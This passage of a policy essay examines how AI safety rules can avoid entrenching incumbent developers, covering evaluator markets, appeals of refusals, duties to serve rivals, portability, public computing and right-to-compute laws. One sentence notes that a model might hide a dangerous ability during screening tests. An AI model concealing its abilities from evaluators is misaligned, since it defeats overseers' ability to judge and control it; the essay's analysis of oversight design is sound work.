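The table compares quick and slow defenders, using invented rates.

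| Share of remaining flaws fixed each month | After 1 month | After 4 months | After 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 48% | 68% |
| 3% | 3% | 11% | 19% |

The quick defenders fix more in four months than the slow ones do in seven. The slow ones would need about 21 months to fix 48 per cent, far longer than open-weight developers have recently taken to catch up. Help with installing repairs would probably do the slow defenders more good than another few months of restriction.

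This calculation works poorly for biological weapons. If a defence takes years to prepare, a seven-month delay postpones the danger but leaves people almost as vulnerable when it ends. Restriction would have to last much longer, which would require every developer able to build such a model, including those in China, to withhold the same ability.

The harm done by restricting access depends on who is left out and for how long. Those left out include defenders, such as the company that had to turn to a Chinese model after the July attack. A short restriction may do little harm to most others, but a long one gives approved companies time to win customers and leaves excluded researchers with fewer chances to find faults. If a comparable open-weight model appears in the meantime, attackers can use that instead, and restrictions on the closed model will mainly affect people who obey them.

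## Which rules could protect the public without protecting incumbents?

A safety rule can help the leading companies by costing small firms more, driving some of them out of the market, leaving customers without alternatives, or letting the remaining providers refuse people without explanation. These problems need different remedies. Cheaper testing helps small developers stay in business but doesn't help a customer whom Anthropic has turned away. That customer could use a right of appeal, though it wouldn't add another provider.

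### Safety duties that follow the danger

A fixed computing threshold can come to cover smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. Partly for this reason, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes regulating leading companies instead of individual models, which would also cover models that a company uses only internally. This would spare newcomers the cost of complying, but a small company with one dangerous model could escape regulation. Legislators who prefer to regulate models could require an agency to review the threshold every year. Companies would lobby over each review, so the agency would have to publish the evidence behind any change.

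Tying duties to tested abilities, as Anthropic has suggested, reduces the cost for harmless models. Suppose a screening test costs $50,000, full compliance costs $2 million, and one model in 20 shows a dangerous ability. A developer's expected cost is:

$50,000 + 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $150,000

That is less than a tenth of what it would pay if full compliance were required for every model. The test is the weak point, because a model might hide an ability or show it only after further training. A leading company that helped write the test could also choose one that its own models pass easily.

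Public funding could remove the screening cost too. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models at public expense, and a levy on the largest developers could pay for more. But a small budget would produce a queue, which hurts a start-up more than a fee does. A deadline would help. For example, a developer could release its model if the agency had not objected within 30 days. Developers might then submit incomplete information and wait for the deadline to pass, so the period should start only once the file is complete. The agency could abuse that condition by repeatedly asking for more documents, unless the law limited how often it could ask.

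An expiry date makes legislators reconsider a rule after a few years, as Congress has long done with some surveillance powers. It would have forced a vote on the Civil Aeronautics Board long before Congress deregulated airlines in 1978. When a rule comes up for renewal, companies that have already paid to comply may want to keep it, and companies that never formed because of it can't testify against it. The law could require an independent report, completed before the vote, on how many firms had entered the market and what dangers the rule had prevented.

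### A public agency or licensed private evaluators?

A public agency may lack the staff and money to keep up with AI. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, so the regulators, unlike a public agency, would need to win customers. Ball builds on this idea but would make joining voluntary and give developers that join protection from some lawsuits.

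| | Public agency | Regulatory markets | Ball's private governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the technical standards? | The agency | Licensed private regulators, to meet the government's goals | Licensed private bodies |
| Must developers take part? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What does the developer gain? | Permission to operate | Permission to operate, and a choice of regulator | Protection from liability for customers' misuse |
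| What keeps the evaluator strict? | Courts, legislators and public scrutiny | The government measures results and can revoke a licence | Revoking a licence also removes its clients' protection |

To address the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, for example, Hadfield and Clark's plan would have the government set a date by which every frontier developer, open or closed, must hire a licensed testing company. An expert group would license only testers whose methods gave high confidence that a model could not help make such a weapon, even if a skilled attacker tried to get around its safeguards. The testers would compete to find cheaper or better methods.

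Licensing private regulators could help newcomers. Several countries could license the same regulator, so a small developer might satisfy all of them with one set of tests. Regulators could also specialise. Ball suggests separate standards for open-weight models, whose developers can't monitor users.

Ball's liability protection is less helpful to start-ups. A large company has more to lose in court, so it gains more from the protection, and it can more easily pay for certification. A start-up that can't pay would remain exposed to lawsuits. A cautious bank might then refuse to buy from it, so certification could become a condition of doing business even though the scheme is voluntary. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful conduct, and Ball suggests that legislators could limit it to smaller disasters, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage.

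Both plans also come from people with connections to the industry or to advocates of independent verification. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, and Ball was a fellow at Fathom, which campaigns for laws on such verification. Their arguments don't depend on these connections, but legislators should know about them.

### Why evaluators might compete to be lenient

A developer that chooses its own evaluator has a reason to choose a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this risk and give two examples of weak oversight, the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the Federal Aviation Administration's reliance on Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They also warn that two or three developers may be too few to support a competitive market of regulators. Frontier AI has about that many leading developers, so the plan may work least well for the most dangerous systems.

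In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled how a government could pay private regulators to be careful. In their model, careful testing costs a regulator more than it earns, and a lax regulator catches nobody. Some developers behave safely only if they see that their regulator is careful.

Suppose careful testing leaves a regulator with a loss of 1 and lax testing leaves it with 0, before any government payment. If the government pays 2 per developer, the results are:

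| When the government pays | Careful regulator | Lax regulator | Better choice for the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 2 | Lax |
| Only for catching unsafe behaviour | −1 | 0 | Lax |
| Unless the regulator missed unsafe behaviour | 1 | 0 | Careful |

A careful regulator paid a bounty for each violation it catches earns no bounties once it has deterred developers from breaking the rules. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend the last arrangement.

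The table assumes that the government discovers every violation a regulator missed. If it pays g and discovers only a share d of them, careful testing is the better choice when:

g × d > 1

If the payment is 2, the government must discover more than half. So it still needs its own experts, and private evaluators save it less work than they might seem to.

Ball would deter leniency by punishing a lax evaluator's clients as well. If one client's model caused a major harm because the evaluator was negligent, the government could revoke the evaluator's licence, and every client would lose its protection from lawsuits. Developers would have a reason to avoid an evaluator with a bad reputation. But if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all used the same evaluator, officials might hesitate to expose so much of the industry to lawsuits at once. Small clients would also lose their protection over a mistake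 they had no part in, and would have less money to survive the lawsuits.

Another approach is to stop developers from choosing and paying their evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) discusses separating the two roles through a common fund. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Large developers might try to influence the fund or the nonprofit through its board, so small firms and independent researchers would need seats too.

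States have begun to build such systems. Illinois will require audits of the largest developers, and in September 2026 California's governor signed two bills on independent evaluation. CIO Dive reported that one sets out how outside organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and that the other creates a registry of auditors with standards for their independence. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom, and Fathom (2026) reports that Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. In ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*, Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that outside experts can keep pace with AI "instead of freezing a single test into law". The same flexibility would let evaluators lower their standards, so they need the oversight described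 above.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

The law could require a company that restricts a model to publish its criteria, tell customers when it gives them a weaker model, explain refusals and let an outside party review them. These duties would limit providers' control over who gets AI reasoning. Anthropic already does some of this voluntarily, but a law would stop it or a competitor from going back to hidden limits like Fable 5's.

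If a company explains a refusal by revealing exactly which words triggered its filter, a criminal can rephrase the request. The company could instead name the category, such as "virology", and say whether the problem was the request or the customer's credentials. An honest researcher could then supply better credentials, and an attacker would learn little about the filter.

Appeals also cost money. If one in a thousand of Claude's roughly 245 million monthly users appealed each month and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each case, Anthropic would need about 255 full-time reviewers. A service with a thousandth as many users would need about a quarter of one person's time. Because this cost grows with the number of users, it burdens small firms less than an annual audit does. A company could reserve outside review for closed accounts and refused applications, and use a second automated check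 for single questions.

The company shouldn't choose the outside reviewer, for the same reason it shouldn't choose its evaluator. The same rights should apply when the government makes the decision, as it did with Fable 5 in June.

### A duty to serve rivals

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) proposes applying the laws used for railways, telephone networks and other utilities to AI. Under a non-discrimination rule, a company could sell both a model and an app built on it, but would have to treat competing apps as it treats its own. It would also have to publish its prices and charge similar customers the same, because it could otherwise exclude a rival by setting a price too high for the rival to pay.

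American antitrust law gives rivals little help here. Narechania and Sitaraman explain that in 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a claim by internet providers that AT&T had charged them too much for access to its lines. AT&T had no duty to deal with them, so it didn't have to treat them as well as its own service. Antitrust cases also come after the damage is done and can take years, which is too slow for a start-up that has lost access to the only model it uses.

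Under a non-discrimination duty, Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf just because OpenAI might buy it. If computing power was short, Anthropic would have had to ration it by a rule that applied to all similar customers.

Utility rules usually allow limited exceptions to the duty to serve, and AI would need one for safety. A provider could use that exception to refuse any rival, on the grounds that the rival might distil the model, misuse it or build a dangerous model of its own. The claim would rarely be false, since almost any capable customer poses some risk, and a regulator without technical staff would have trouble disputing it.

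A narrower exception would require the provider to:

- name a specific danger, such as help with making pathogens;
- show that this customer poses more of it than customers it still serves;
- apply the same limit to its own products and partners;
- choose the mildest restriction that works, and review it after a fixed period.

The most important part of the rule would be the comparison with the company's own products. If Anthropic stopped outside security firms from letting their customers prompt Mythos but let Claude Security's customers do so, it would have to explain why its own customers were safer. It might have a good reason, such as being able to monitor them more closely, but an outside firm could then offer equally close monitoring.

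Narechania and Sitaraman concede that neutrality is hard to enforce. Regulators have to examine prices and business practices in detail or wait for complaints, and a company may be afraid to report the supplier it depends on. They consider structural separation easier to police because it bans a company from a line of business outright. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake, to stop them favouring their own cargo over other shippers'. The equivalent in AI would be to stop cloud companies from owning models or apps. That would end Google's ability to favour Gemini on its own chips, but it would also break up Google, which has taken the most visitors from ChatGPT.

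Utility regulation can also protect incumbents, as it did under the Civil Aeronautics Board. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that a regulation can fail to achieve its purpose and create barriers to entry. Legislators could reduce this risk by imposing duties only on providers with market power and giving the regulator no say over who may enter the market.

### Making it easier to leave

When a rule removes one provider, its customers are less likely to end up with a market leader if they can switch easily. Narechania and Sitaraman point to telephone companies, which had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. The equivalent for a chatbot would be letting users export their conversations, preferences and project files in a format that competitors can read. The EU's data protection law already gives people a right to transfer the personal data they have provided. That would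 cover much of what someone types into a chatbot, but probably not the chatbot's conclusions about them.

Portability can help large firms as well as small ones, because Google could use it to attract ChatGPT's customers. Small firms also have to build the import and export tools, so a public body should provide a free standard version.

Open defaults would address Google's and Microsoft's advantage in distribution. A phone could show its owner a screen for choosing an assistant, and let the chosen one use the same buttons and features as the phone maker's own. Many people would still pick the name they know, which today is ChatGPT, so the choice screen could move users from Google to OpenAI without helping anyone else.

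Businesses need a different kind of portability. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a common programming interface, so that a developer could move an app from an OpenAI model to one from Google or a newcomer. They also want cloud platforms to work together. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers switch and, as adopted, bans switching charges from January 2027. A common interface could become a barrier if the leading company designed it around features that only its own model has.

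Merger control preserves alternatives to dominant firms. Narechania and Sitaraman describe how these firms buy young companies before they become serious competitors. Authorities could block Google from buying Anthropic, for example, but a cloud company can gain much of the same influence by investing in a developer and selling it computing power. Merger reviews should therefore cover large partnerships too. In a bust, authorities might have to choose between letting a market leader buy a failing competitor and letting that competitor close.

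### Public computing and a research commons

Governments could also supply computing power themselves. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a public option, meaning a public service that competes with private ones. They also suggest a research cloud that universities, nonprofits and the government would own together. Konwinski's proposed research commons has a similar purpose.

A modest public cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could let hundreds of research groups run and modify open-weight models without a company's permission. It would not produce a rival to Claude, since at the speed assumed earlier, a training run that reached the American compute threshold would occupy all the chips for almost ten months. The cluster would therefore do more to reduce providers' control over research than to add frontier developers.

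The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024. California's SB 53 calls for a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but the state would still have to pay for building it. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a public programme could end up renting from the large cloud companies and so entrench them further. Other groups could also capture such a programme, for example if a few famous universities controlled the committee that allocates computing time.

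### Right-to-compute laws

Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) requires government limits on owning or using computing resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". This standard could protect someone who runs an open-weight model at home from a broad state ban, while still allowing a narrow rule against a serious danger.

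The law addresses the burden of state rules, but it restrains only "government actions". It gives no rights to a customer whom Anthropic or OpenAI refuses to serve, and a state law can't override a valid federal restriction.

Supporters say such laws help small businesses. ALEC, a group that promotes conservative state legislation, made that argument for a similar bill in New Hampshire. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* notes that the laws have arrived as some of the world's largest companies race to build data centres. The Montana law could help both small businesses and these large companies, because it does not distinguish between a laptop and a data centre.

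The idea has spread slowly. LSSC's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* counted five such proposals in 2026, in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. New Hampshire's bill did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)*, and the state's proposed constitutional amendment also failed. In Ohio, the Mackinac Center supported the principle but warned that a loosely defined "compelling governmental interest" could let regulators justify broad restrictions in the name of safety. A duty to serve rivals has the same weakness if its safety exception is vague.

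### A university laboratory refused a model

Suppose a university laboratory that designs vaccines asks for a leading model with relaxed biology filters. The developer refuses without giving a reason. The laboratory gets some of its funding from a competing AI company, and its researchers suspect that this is why the developer refused.

Under the rules above, the developer would have to publish its criteria and answer the application within, say, ten working days. It might explain that two visiting students had not passed identity checks and that the laboratory kept no record of who used the model. The laboratory could fix both problems and apply again. If the developer instead objected to the laboratory's funding, it would have to show that it had also refused similar laboratories without such funding, or that the funding created a specific danger. The developer could still forbid the laboratory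 to train a competing model on the model's outputs.

If they still disagreed, the laboratory could appeal to a panel of biologists and security experts whom neither side had chosen. Meanwhile, it could run an open-weight model on public computers, though that model might be worse at the task. Portability and merger control would hardly help. Neither would Montana's law, because a private company made the decision.

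The panel would still face a hard choice if a laboratory was honest and competent but its work was dangerous. Suppose 1,000 laboratories had access and each had a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a disaster through theft, error or malice. The chance of a disaster would be about 1 per cent a year. If the disaster cost $1 billion, the expected harm would be about $10,000 per laboratory per year, and the benefits of useful research could easily outweigh it. If it was a pandemic costing $10 trillion, the figure would be $100 million, and the panel might have to refuse nearly all of the laboratories.

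Nobody knows these probabilities well, and the developer and the laboratory would have reasons to prefer different estimates. Instead of refusing access completely, the panel could sometimes let the scientists send their questions to a secure facility, where trained staff would run the model and check the answers before releasing them. This would slow the research, and the scientists would have to reveal unpublished ideas to the staff. They would also still need permission, but no longer from a company that competes with their sponsor.
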